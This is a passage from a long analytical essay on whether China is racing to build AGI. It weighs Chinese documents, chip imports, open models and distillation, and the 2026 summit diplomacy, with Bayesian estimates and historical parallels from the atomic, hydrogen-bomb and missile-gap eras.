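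Both hawks and doves have relied on the idea that texts for a Chinese audience are more honest. Tanner Greer's version is stronger because it concerns plans that officials have to carry out, and misleading those officials could disrupt the real policy. Teaching children a misleading lesson about China's peaceful aims would not disrupt a secret policy, at least for many years.

A reader of the newsletter raised what may be the hardest objection. Rising powers have seldom said they wanted hegemony, and have usually spoken of protecting trade, resisting someone else's empire or recovering lost territory. The reader therefore suspected that Chinese official discourse would look very similar whether or not Beijing wanted hegemony. If so, 12,000 articles have a combined likelihood ratio close to 1, and analysing another 12,000 would not help.

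*Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026) contains letters criticising the method and conclusion of Kang and his co-authors, along with their reply. Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall argued that counting mentions of "the United States" misses the euphemisms Beijing usually uses when it criticises America. Such a count would miss Qing Yuan's recent complaint in *Qiushi* that "individual countries" were imposing export controls. The critics also argue that even if Beijing's goals have stayed the same, it has taken more risks as it has grown stronger. Similarly, China could hold to one AI goal for years and pursue it much harder once it had enough chips.

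Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden administration, accused Kang and his co-authors of choosing evidence in a way that makes it easy to mistake an absence of evidence for evidence of absence. Minran Liu, who reports this criticism in Pearls and Irritations' *We want to know what China wants*, calls it important but thinks it also applies to hawks, who can treat Chinese weapons, Chinese anger at American deployments and even Chinese fear of containment as signs of ambition. Liu asks people who believe that China wants to dominate what evidence would change their minds. Liu thinks anyone who answers "nothing" has assumed China's intentions instead of investigating them.

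Kaiser Kuo (2025), introducing a podcast interview with the three authors in *Transcript*, calls the question perhaps the best litmus test of someone's overall posture towards China. He says he shares their general view and thinks American hawks project their own country's experience onto China. If he is right about the litmus test, we could predict an analyst's conclusion fairly well from their posture before they had read any documents, and we would learn more from that conclusion about the analyst than about China.

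### Different observers watch different things

In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied how governments judge an adversary's intentions. She used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to compare British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s with American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. If the theory of costly signals described these observers well, they should have ignored statements that were easy to make and revised their views after actions that required sacrifice.

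Policymakers have often interpreted an adversary's actions to fit what they already believed. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, was convinced that the Soviet Union was expansionist and remained so after Mikhail Gorbachev made major concessions. Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought the Soviets were merely opportunistic and still thought so after they invaded Afghanistan. Hawks tended to dismiss reassuring acts as deception or as the result of the adversary's economic trouble. Leaders also gave a lot of weight to private meetings. Reagan's impressions of Gorbachev helped change his view of Soviet intentions, and Neville Chamberlain relied on Hitler's private assurances.

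Intelligence agencies focused on different evidence. They mostly counted weapons, which they had the staff and methods to track, and inferred intentions from the totals. American analysts sometimes reasoned in a circle, using assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then inferring intentions from those estimates.

Yarhi-Milo did not try to determine which observers were right, and all three of her cases concern Western democracies judging authoritarian rivals. Still, analysts of Chinese AI seem to show a similar pattern. CSET, which has the staff to read thousands of scientific papers, draws conclusions from them, while the Jamestown article traces phrases through Party documents and ChinaTalk's Skeptic keeps returning to money. Each of these analysts might reasonably think the others give too much weight to the wrong evidence.

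Her findings also suggest that documents may influence policy less than the people who study them would like. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under Carter, said that when he briefed the president on the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, he had to remember that Carter had met Brezhnev and he himself had not. Trump has now hosted Xi at the White House. If he behaves like the leaders in Yarhi-Milo's study, his personal impression of Xi could influence American policy more than anything in the "AI Plus" opinions.

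## What do China's spending, chips and reactions to US moves show?

Analysts who distrust official documents can look instead at what China does. In February 2026 Chan said he would expect three things if Beijing were racing to AGI. It would import as many advanced American chips as possible, take over companies' data centres to build one centralised computing system, and move Chinese companies away from publishing their best models. He saw none of these. Much more evidence has appeared since, especially about chips, but China's conduct, like its documents, can have several explanations.

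### Spending and computing power

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings, an average of about $160 billion each. Chinese companies spend far less. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance, which created TikTok, planned 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion) of capital spending for 2026, about a seventh of the American average.

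Chinese figures go out of date quickly. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan over three years, or about $18 billion a year. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that by October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of one Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 5500 graphics card. The cards' combined list price exceeded $35 billion, which is about twice Alibaba's promised annual spending but only 5% of the four American companies' spending for 2026.

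The gap in cluster size is harder to measure. American companies have built clusters with hundreds of thousands of chips. Several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026. They also use older Nvidia chips, Chinese chips and rented capacity abroad, so the H200 count does not give the size of their largest clusters.

A country that is short of chips looks much the same whether or not it wants to race:

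observed effort = the smaller of (effort wanted, effort possible)

Chinese companies' low spending is weak evidence of China's intentions, because American export controls and smaller budgets limit what they can do. Suppose China could put 100,000 advanced chips into frontier research and used them all. Its government might want only that many, or it might want a million. If the supply then rose to 300,000 and China used only 120,000, an analyst would learn that it wanted about 120,000.

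Analysts can get around this problem by looking at how Beijing divides the chips it has, since even a government with few chips must decide who gets them. They can also watch what happens when the shortage eases, as it has twice.

### The H20 and H200 chips

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market, limiting its performance to comply with US export controls. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export it to China, which stopped sales, but in July it said it would grant the licences. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security "backdoors" in the chip. Nvidia denied there were any. In August Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20.

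Beijing gave up relatively little by turning away the H20. The H200 was a better test because it is much more useful for training models, and no Chinese chip matches it yet. Brookings recounts that Trump announced in December 2025 that the United States would license H200 sales to China, and that Joe Biden's former national security adviser called the decision "nuts". American officials then seem to have wanted the sales to go ahead. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, pressed his staff to approve them faster. By May 2026 Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the chip.

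But few chips arrived. In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026)). That month, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy a limited number, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, to train models, but should prefer Chinese chips for running models. In August, ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 chips each (Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026)).

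By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters, while Beijing withheld approval for large imports. Nvidia then stopped shipping. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family to China in the third quarter.

Those two figures are hard to reconcile. An eight-chip H200 server cost about 2 million yuan in China a year earlier, or roughly $35,000 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 70,000 chips, not 600,000. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stockpile as sales, or the anonymous sources overestimated it. Only the larger stockpile would be enough for a cluster on the American scale.

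Chinese companies clearly wanted more chips than they got. By the end of October the price of that server had tripled to more than 6 million yuan, and servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the US doesn't allow China to buy, cost more than 20 million. A government determined to reach AGI first would have had a strong reason to let the H200s in. The companies' demand is weaker evidence about AGI, because they also need chips to serve ordinary customers.

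Analysts have offered several explanations for Beijing's caution:

- **Self-reliance.** Every Nvidia chip a Chinese company buys is a sale that Huawei or another Chinese chipmaker loses. This explains why officials allowed H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and wanted Chinese chips elsewhere. It fits less well with the order for 3 million RTX cards, unless Beijing blocks those too.
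- **Security.** Officials may really have feared backdoors or a remote shut-off. But if they considered the chips dangerous, it is odd that they let leading companies have 10,000 each.
- **Bargaining.** By appearing not to need the H200, Beijing might get Washington to offer something better, such as Blackwell chips. If so, it had not worked by November, when Washington tightened its rules instead.

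Beijing could also have expected Washington to change its mind again, as it had over the H20. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained chip sales to China by saying that America wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to its technology, which gave Chinese officials an obvious reason to refuse to buy.

The H200 episode is good evidence against a Chinese sprint to AGI but much weaker evidence against a long race. If racing means giving up other goals for speed, a government that holds back chips to protect its own chipmakers is not racing, at least for now. But Chinese leaders who expected AGI in 15 years could reasonably do the same, building a domestic chip industry first so that Washington could not cut off supplies as AGI approached.

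Chinese companies also lost less computing power to Beijing's limits than the import figures suggest. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Washington had allowed each buyer up to about 100,000 H200s, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Companies could have used chips in data centres abroad, and some already rent capacity in Southeast Asia. Smuggling adds an unknown number of chips. If Beijing was mainly restricting where the chips went, rather than the number available to Chinese companies, its caution is weaker evidence of how fast it wants to develop AI.

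### Pooled computing and open models

Chan's second indicator was centralised computing. China plans a "nationwide integrated computing network", which Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, describes as a long-term effort to make better use of scattered data centres, many of them in inland provinces. The plan could also be read as preparation for a crash programme, but in February Chan found no sign that Beijing was taking over the data centres of Alibaba or Tencent.

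More recently, Beijing decided which companies could import H200 chips, and it let several have about 10,000 each instead of sending them all to one laboratory. A government that was racing but had few chips would gain a lot by pooling them for a single large training run. But American companies are racing without pooling theirs, so the lack of a central cluster is only modest evidence that China isn't racing.

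Beijing had not moved companies towards closed models by the autumn either. In a September essay on the news site Shanghai Observer, Zhou Li (2026) describes three leading Chinese models whose developers published the full weights, the numbers anyone needs to run a model on their own machines. They are Moonshot's Kimi K3 (released in July), DeepSeek's V4 Pro (final version released in August) and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Kimi K3 ranked fourth of 189 models tested by the firm Artificial Analysis, so the companies were publishing current models rather than old ones they had finished with.

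Chan reasons that a government in an AI race would want to protect its advantage by keeping such models private. That argument is more convincing for a country that is ahead, because one that is behind has less to protect and its companies can hurt the leader by giving away similar models. Zhou writes that cheap open models challenge businesses that rely on closed ones for their profits, and those profits help to pay for American data centres. Companies can also publish one model while keeping a better one for their own research.

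Open models are therefore slight evidence for the fast-follower and application-first hypotheses. The evidence would be stronger if Beijing let a Chinese company publish a model that was clearly better than every American one.

### Could there be a secret programme?

Chan also asks whether Beijing might be hiding a Chinese Manhattan Project. He points out that official documents mention AGI openly and that cities host state-backed institutes with AGI in their names. He argues that if Beijing wanted to conceal its interest, it would probably stop company founders from talking about AGI so much. But silencing them might expose a secret programme, because foreigners would notice if they all went quiet at once.

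Physical traces are harder to control. Zhou mentions a 75-megawatt data centre in Finland that can hold 60,000 processors, or 1.25 kilowatts per processor. At that rate, a secret cluster of 100,000 would need about 125 megawatts, along with substations and cooling equipment that satellites could see. Supplying the cluster might leave companies with fewer chips than they had ordered. Well-known researchers might also stop publishing or leave their jobs.

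None of these traces would necessarily reveal the purpose. China has many large data centres, and one more that was said to serve video customers would look ordinary. A hidden buyer and strong commercial demand would explain the rise in H200 prices equally well. A programme inside an existing company would be the hardest to find, since it could use staff, buildings and chips that outsiders already knew about.

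Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance of a secret programme, and a 70% chance that foreigners would have noticed it if it were large and separate. If nobody has noticed anything, the estimate should fall to about 3%. For a programme hidden inside a company, which foreigners had only a 20% chance of noticing, the same 10% estimate should fall only to about 8%. Finding no traces is therefore good evidence against a vast state project but weak evidence against a quiet arrangement between the government and one or two laboratories.

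### Distillation

*Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, distilled its models on a large scale, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported similar activity, according to Brookings. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported.

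People disagree about how much distillation helps Chinese developers. In November, Reuters quoted an unnamed American official as saying that Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Brookings also considers it a partial explanation, because distillation has limits and Chinese laboratories publish real innovations that American AI leaders recognise. The companies accusing Chinese laboratories of distillation compete with them, so their claims about its scale call for some caution.

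Distillation is strong evidence that Chinese companies are currently following, but weak evidence that they only want to follow. Any company that is behind has a reason to distil, whether it wants to remain a fast follower, overtake the leader as soon as it can, or just have cheap models for factories and phones.

If American companies stopped releasing better models, Chinese companies would have less to distil, so their progress would slow whether or not they wanted it to, as the follower's does in Gan's model.

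### Weighing the conduct

The table gives rough guesses at how probable each finding would be under each hypothesis. Other readers may prefer different numbers.

| Finding | Unconditional racer | Conditional racer | Fast follower | Application-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies spend far less than American ones | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Beijing holds back most H200s | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
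| No centralised computing | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Best models published openly | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Large-scale distillation | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.6 |

If a reader starts with 25% on each hypothesis, learning only about the H200s would lower the combined probability of the two kinds of racer from 50% to 33%. Learning only about distillation would raise the probability of a fast follower from 25% to 30%.

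If the reader multiplies all five rows, the chance that China is racing falls to 17%, but this counts some evidence more than once. Low spending, few H200s and no central cluster could all follow from one decision to build up China's chip industry first. Keeping only the H200 row from those three gives 26%. If the reader also thinks patient racers are common enough to raise both racers' H200 probability from 0.25 to 0.5, the chance rises to 42%. The estimate depends heavily on how soon Chinese leaders expect AGI.

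The two racer columns are identical because the United States has been racing throughout. To tell the two kinds of racer apart, analysts need to know how China reacts when American behaviour changes.

### Before and after the chip controls

On 7 October 2022, the United States announced sweeping controls on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. China's ambition in AI, and some of its interest in AGI, came earlier and so cannot have been a response to those controls. The State Council published its national AI plan in 2017, and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020.

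This is slight evidence against the idea that American controls created China's ambition. It is weaker evidence against the view that China is a conditional racer, which requires only that China sped up because of the United States. A conditional racer could have had a modest AGI programme in 2020 and a much larger one in 2023.

Analysts can compare commitments before and after the US export controls to see whether China's investment in chips sped up. China's main state investment fund for semiconductors raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The second round was 47% larger than the first. If the third had been 47% larger than the second, it would have raised about 300 billion yuan, so the extra 44 billion might be a response to the controls.

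But two earlier rounds are too few to establish a trend. The 2019 round came a few months after Washington restricted sales to Huawei, so the "before" period already included a reaction to American pressure. And the fund supports chips for cars and phones as well as AI, so it is better evidence that controls made Beijing keener on self-reliance than that they made it keener on AGI.

Other shocks make these comparisons harder. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after the controls. When the Politburo mentioned 通用人工智能 the following April, it could have been responding to either or both. The 2017 plan is similarly hard to interpret because it followed victories over the world's best Go players by AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 came three months before both the H20 restrictions and the Politburo's second study session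 on AI. If China's leaders sounded more ambitious that April, they might have been angry at Washington or encouraged by DeepSeek.

Analysts would like to know whether Beijing reacts more to technical successes by American or American-owned companies, such as AlphaGo and ChatGPT, or to American policy, such as the chip controls. This matters because a slower pace in American laboratories would change only the technical successes.

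Economists often separate such effects with a method called *difference in differences*. They compare the change in the affected group with the change in a similar group that the policy did not touch. For example, other governments also saw ChatGPT but did not face the chip controls. Suppose Chinese public spending on frontier AI had risen from 10 to 20 units in the two years after October 2022, and spending in those other countries had risen from 10 to 16:

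effect of the controls = (20 − 10) − (16 − 10) = 4

On those invented figures, the controls would explain 4 of the 10 extra units and ChatGPT the other 6. In practice, no other country resembles China closely enough for this comparison. France and India have smaller technology industries, and their governments were also reacting to the rivalry between the US and China. Beijing also doesn't publish a figure for AGI spending.

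Analysts could also compare Beijing's support for large training runs with its support for robots, which need fewer of the restricted chips. If the controls made Beijing race, support for training runs should have grown faster than support for robots after 2022. But ChatGPT would have produced the same difference, because it too made large models look more valuable than robots.

China's response when the US eases restrictions might also show whether pressure drove its behavior. The H20 and H200 episodes are imperfect tests because Washington allowed more chip sales to China, but American laboratories were not slowing down. A conditional racer concerned about the pace of American AI had no reason to relax and should have welcomed the extra chips. One concerned about containment might have seen the sales as only a small concession, since Washington still withheld the best chips. Beijing's caution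 therefore counts against both kinds of racer, as the table shows, but does not help distinguish between them.

### The September calls for a slower pace

In September 2026, American laboratories came closer than ever to offering the test that analysts had lacked. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with Dario Amodei's proposal to pace frontier development, in what a caption in The Straits Times called a rare agreement. China's reaction was mostly dismissive. According to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), Beijing called some of the American warnings "fearmongering" and saw the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back.

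Beijing's response doesn't settle whether it would accept mutual restraint, though a hawk could say that China was offered a slowdown and refused. Beijing was responding to a slowdown that companies had only proposed and that the American government had rejected. Amodei's plan would also have preserved America's lead. Even a Chinese leadership that badly wanted mutual restraint might have doubted that it was being offered any.

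Suppose an unconditional racer would have reacted this dismissively with probability 0.8, and a conditional racer, which had more reason to show interest, with probability 0.6. The likelihood ratio is about 1.33, so a reader who considered the two equally likely should now give the unconditional racer a probability of 57%. A fast follower or an application-first developer might also have been dismissive, since neither has much use for a treaty on frontier AI.

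Chinese officials acknowledged some dangers. In 2024, China published an AI safety framework that addressed loss of control, and it expanded on it in 2025, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026). Those texts came before the American laboratories' campaign, so Beijing can't have written them in response to it. Thorbecke notes that a later framework warns that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend".

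Beijing has also been turning its principles into rules under which AI agents are supposed to leave decisions to the user. Those rules could burden companies somewhat, so they are better evidence of concern than a speech is. But they govern how people use AI, so a company could follow all of them and still train larger models as fast as it liked.

Hengesbaugh is more hopeful in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, interpreting State Security Minister Chen Yixin's September essay as a sign that both countries have reasons to want stronger governance. That may be true, but China's interest in controlling AI at home doesn't show that it would accept a limit on its own progress. A government that feared losing control of society could want both strict rules for the public and a fast-moving national laboratory.

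Beijing had other chances to respond over the next few weeks. Xi urged AI safeguards when he visited the White House on 24 September, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) reports that, according to China's readout, Xi offered to continue an AI dialogue and jointly prevent "misuse and abuse" of the technology. Misuse mostly means people using AI to do harm, such as through cyberattacks, and two countries could cooperate against it without either slowing its AI development. Shortly before the visit, Campbell (2026) had judged in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that limited cooperation of this kind was more likely than a sweeping agreement to slow AI.

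### The Shenzhen meeting

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but "didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) also quotes him as saying the same day that he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it.

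Trump, who had an interest in announcing a success, said Xi had agreed to guardrails. Xi's reported remarks were more general. He called for the United States and China to address AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The same is true of a second reported agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the US government said both leaders believed humans should always be involved in major military decisions made with AI. Neither side explained how this would work. It was also less of a change than it might seem, because Xi and Joe Biden had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement would stop a country from building AGI.

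On the public record, Xi was asking for cooperation and Trump was resisting rules. Doves can reasonably count this as some evidence for a conditional racer, but Xi took little risk by asking. In the earlier signalling example, a racing government would lose 15 units if it had to admit foreign inspectors. If Xi thought there was a 5% chance that Trump would accept serious limits, the expected loss from proposing them was 0.05 × 15, or 0.75 units. A racing government would accept that loss to look more responsible than Washington. If Xi had put the chance at 50%, the expected loss would have been 7.5 units, and the same proposal would have been far more convincing.

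Suppose a conditional racer would have called for cooperation with probability 0.8 and an unconditional racer with probability 0.7. A reader who had raised the probability that China is an unconditional racer to 57% in September would then lower it to about 54%. A fast follower or an application-first developer would be about as likely to make the call, since both could endorse human control without changing their plans.

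Xi also had reasons unrelated to AI for being agreeable. The two sides were discussing tariff cuts on about $60 billion of goods, and their trade truce was due to expire in January.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington restricted China's remote access to advanced American chips. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify their users, and sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face extra licensing requirements, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026). If China's leaders were watching for American restraint, they would have seen the opposite that week, so their behaviour in Shenzhen can't show how they would have responded to restraint.

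## How were similar questions about rivals settled in the past?

Nobody has yet seen how Beijing would respond to real American restraint on AI. But Americans have had to guess at a rival's plans before, and historians can sometimes check those guesses against later evidence. Five cases are relevant to the argument about China: the German atomic bomb, the Soviet hydrogen bomb, the missile gap, Soviet biological weapons and China's nuclear build-up.

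### The German atomic bomb

Most of the scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb, including Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, did so mainly because they feared that the Nazis were building one, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). They based this fear on Germany's capability, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, had stayed in Germany.

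Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) write in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* that Germany never started a programme to build a bomb. It had a small research project on nuclear energy, which cost about 10 million marks, while the American bomb cost $2 billion. They estimate that a mark was about as great a burden on the German economy as a dollar was on the American one, so the German effort was roughly 1/200 of the size. In early 1942 the German army gave up the project to concentrate on weapons it could use soon.

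During the war, Allied scientists had some evidence that Germany was not rushing to build an atomic bomb. German journals published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays, many by the people a bomb project would have needed. Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist in Britain, studied the journals for the first few years of the war and found no sign of a crash programme. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, read a German paper that suggested its writers were far behind, but he warned that they might be feigning ignorance.

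Germany could easily have published one paper as a trick, but publishing five hundred would have taken time its physicists needed to design a bomb. The journals were therefore better evidence than any German denial would have been. A lack of papers could also be evidence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on fission, and he correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb. German intelligence seems to have missed the American project, even though the project's uranium plants at Oak Ridge came to use nearly 1% of US electricity.

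The Americans settled the question of a German atomic bomb by sending a mission called Alsos across Europe behind the Allied armies. It reached the university at Strasbourg in November 1944. According to HistoryNet, the German scientists it caught would not talk, but Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, found papers that included correspondence with Heisenberg. He concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and would not have one in a reasonable time. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* dates the final confirmation to the end of the war, when the mission captured the remaining laboratories and scientists.

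So the answer came about five years after the fear began, and more than two years after the German army had lost interest. The American project continued anyway. By then it had great momentum, and its purpose had shifted from deterring Germany to attacking Japan.

It was harder to establish whether the German scientists had wanted to build a bomb. In 1945 the British held ten of them at Farm Hall and secretly recorded their conversations. When the transcripts came out in 1992, many people expected them to end the argument. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) describes how the journalist Thomas Powers cited the transcripts as evidence that Heisenberg had kept the bomb from Hitler, while the historian Paul Lawrence Rose cited them as proof of Heisenberg's guilt.

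Both views could find support in the transcripts. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the others that they would have succeeded if they had all wanted Germany to win. Erich Bagge called it absurd for Weizsäcker to say that he had not wanted the project to succeed, and added that not all of them had felt that way. The record is also incomplete, because the listeners transcribed only what they thought important and then reused the discs.

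Historians have mostly taken the transcripts to confirm Mark Walker's view that German officials and scientists did not expect a bomb to be ready in time for a war they thought they would win quickly. Popp and his co-authors agree with Walker that the Nazi state made no large effort to build one, but deny that the scientists worked as hard as they could. Specialists now have records of private conversations and 400 secret reports to draw on. They agree about the size of the programme but, after eighty years, still disagree about what its members intended.

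### The Soviet hydrogen bomb

The closest parallel to the argument about China began in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. According to the historian Vince Houghton, American experts had thought 1953 was the earliest probable date for a test, so they were wrong by almost four years. The US government then had to decide whether to develop a hydrogen bomb, known as the "Super". Members of the Atomic Energy Commission described it as a weapon that could obliterate 100 square miles or more, in a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*.

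The commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer. They gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years, but none of the eight members present would endorse a high-priority programme (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Six wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted it to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it, and would have made American restraint depend on the Soviet response.

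The majority argued that an American Super would not deter the Soviets from building one, and that if the Soviets ever used theirs, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. If that was right, restraint was safe whether or not Stalin reciprocated, so the majority did not need to know what he intended.

Fermi and Rabi's proposal depended more on detecting violations. The committee believed that nobody could be sure a design worked without testing it, and Fermi and Rabi thought existing instruments would very probably detect a test. That was reasonable, because the Americans had just detected the Soviet Union's unannounced atomic test.

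Supporters of the hydrogen bomb replied that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. President Harry Truman sided with them on 31 January 1950, with almost no evidence about the Soviet program. According to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, the United States had no information about Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb until the Soviets first tested one in August 1953.

Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* has since used Russian archives to reconstruct what Moscow was doing. Soviet spies had been reporting on American ideas for a hydrogen bomb since 1945, and a small Soviet team began theoretical work in 1946. In March 1948 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave a Soviet agent in London a detailed description of an American design. The Soviet government ordered more research that June. Andrei Sakharov soon joined a new group working on the bomb and invented a different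 design within months.

Soviet leaders took Fuchs's report as proof of an intensive American effort, according to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*. They enlarged their own programme partly in response, although the American work was still mostly theoretical and its main design would never have worked.

The 1948 orders were only to check whether such a bomb was feasible. Soviet officials had recommendations for a larger programme by mid-1949, but the top leaders put off any new decision until Truman's announcement. Four days later a government committee took up the subject, and on 26 February 1950 the government ordered a one-megaton bomb, to be ready by 1954. Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* also prints a memo in which Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the programme, told the scientists to make every effort. He sent it a month after the first large American test in November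 1952.

Until August 1949, Soviet leaders had deliberately concentrated on the atomic bomb. Once it worked, they had people and money to spare, and might have ordered a hydrogen bomb in 1950 whatever Truman did. This chronology therefore may not support the dovish reading that the Soviet Union would race only if the United States did.

Suppose that if Stalin was waiting for Washington, there was an 80% chance that he would give the order within four weeks of Truman's announcement. Suppose also that if he was determined to build the bomb anyway, he was equally likely to give the order at any time in 1950, so the chance of his giving it in those four weeks was about 1 in 13, or 8%. The likelihood ratio is then 10, and someone who began at even odds should be 91% confident that Stalin was waiting.

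But a determined Stalin would also have known about Truman's announcement, and it might have prompted him to decide at once. If the probability of that was 0.5, the ratio falls to 1.6 and the confidence to 62%. The same difficulty arises whenever Beijing acts soon after Washington.

Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and Beria from going ahead, and that they would have taken American restraint for a trick or for weakness and exploited it. David Holloway, the leading Western historian of the Soviet bomb, also doubted that Stalin would have reciprocated, citing Stalin's "malevolent and suspicious personality", according to Amok Dispatch's summary of Holloway's book.

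The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) describes an episode from 1941 that supports them. A Soviet spy in London sent Moscow a British report showing that an atomic bomb was feasible. The report was accurate, but Beria apparently suspected disinformation, partly because the material from that group of spies seemed too good. Since he distrusted his own agents, he is unlikely to have trusted an American pledge.

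None of these witnesses is ideal. Sakharov was a junior physicist in 1948, without access to the intelligence reports or to Stalin's deliberations. He wrote his memoirs in the 1980s, in internal exile, after he had come to see the Soviet state as "similar to a cancer cell". The American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* recounts that in the 1940s he had believed in the state's ideals and felt certain that his work was necessary. His later opinion of the regime may have affected his judgment of what it would have done.

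Sakharov and Holloway are not fully independent sources either. Late in life, Sakharov guessed that a rival team's design had come from espionage, and he took an article by Holloway as confirmation. Holloway met Sakharov while researching his book. He called the book's analysis of Stalin's policy "incomplete and provisional", a phrase Conquest quotes in his review, *The Project*.

Goncharov had better documents, but he was a veteran of the Soviet weapons programme. He relied mainly on a presidential archive that foreign scholars cannot enter, so they cannot look for papers he left out. Archives also cannot record Stalin's reaction to an American renunciation, because the United States never made one.

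The evidence about speed is much clearer. Holloway concludes that American actions affected the direction and tempo of the Soviet work. American actions had also sped up the earlier atomic bomb project. Stalin authorised that project in 1942, but in May 1945 its leaders were asking for only about 400 more people for their main laboratory. He made it a crash programme after Hiroshima, and by 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people.

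Stalin may therefore have been determined to build these weapons whatever the United States did, though American actions may have affected how hard he tried. If Beijing is similar, an American slowdown would delay Chinese AGI without preventing it. People who want time for safety research would value the delay, but it would not reassure anyone whose main fear is that China will eventually build AGI.

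American success also helped Soviet scientists. When the United States tested a very powerful bomb in March 1954, Soviet physicists realised that an effective design must exist, and they found the principle within weeks. They tested their own version in November 1955. Without the American test they might have taken longer, much as the follower in Gan's model slows when the leader stops.

If the United States had started work on the hydrogen bomb only after the Soviet test of August 1953, it would have had one about half a year after the Soviets, assuming the same pace of development. The first large American test came 33 months after Truman's decision, so a start in August 1953 would have produced a bomb in about May 1956. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, made a similar calculation in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. It assumes that the Soviets would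 have gone no faster and that the American stock of atomic bombs would have kept the country safe in the meantime.

Both American camps misjudged Soviet progress. The committee's majority thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviets would have a hydrogen bomb within ten years, but the Soviets tested a first version in under four. The Super's supporters feared that Moscow was ahead, but it had not yet decided to build one. Documents showing these errors took more than 40 years to emerge.

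### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, Americans began to fear that the Soviets would soon have many more intercontinental missiles than they did. That winter US intelligence thought Moscow might have 500 in the early 1960s. Analysts were extrapolating from a few test flights and from what they assumed Soviet factories could produce. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged them by boasting that his factories turned out rockets like sausages.

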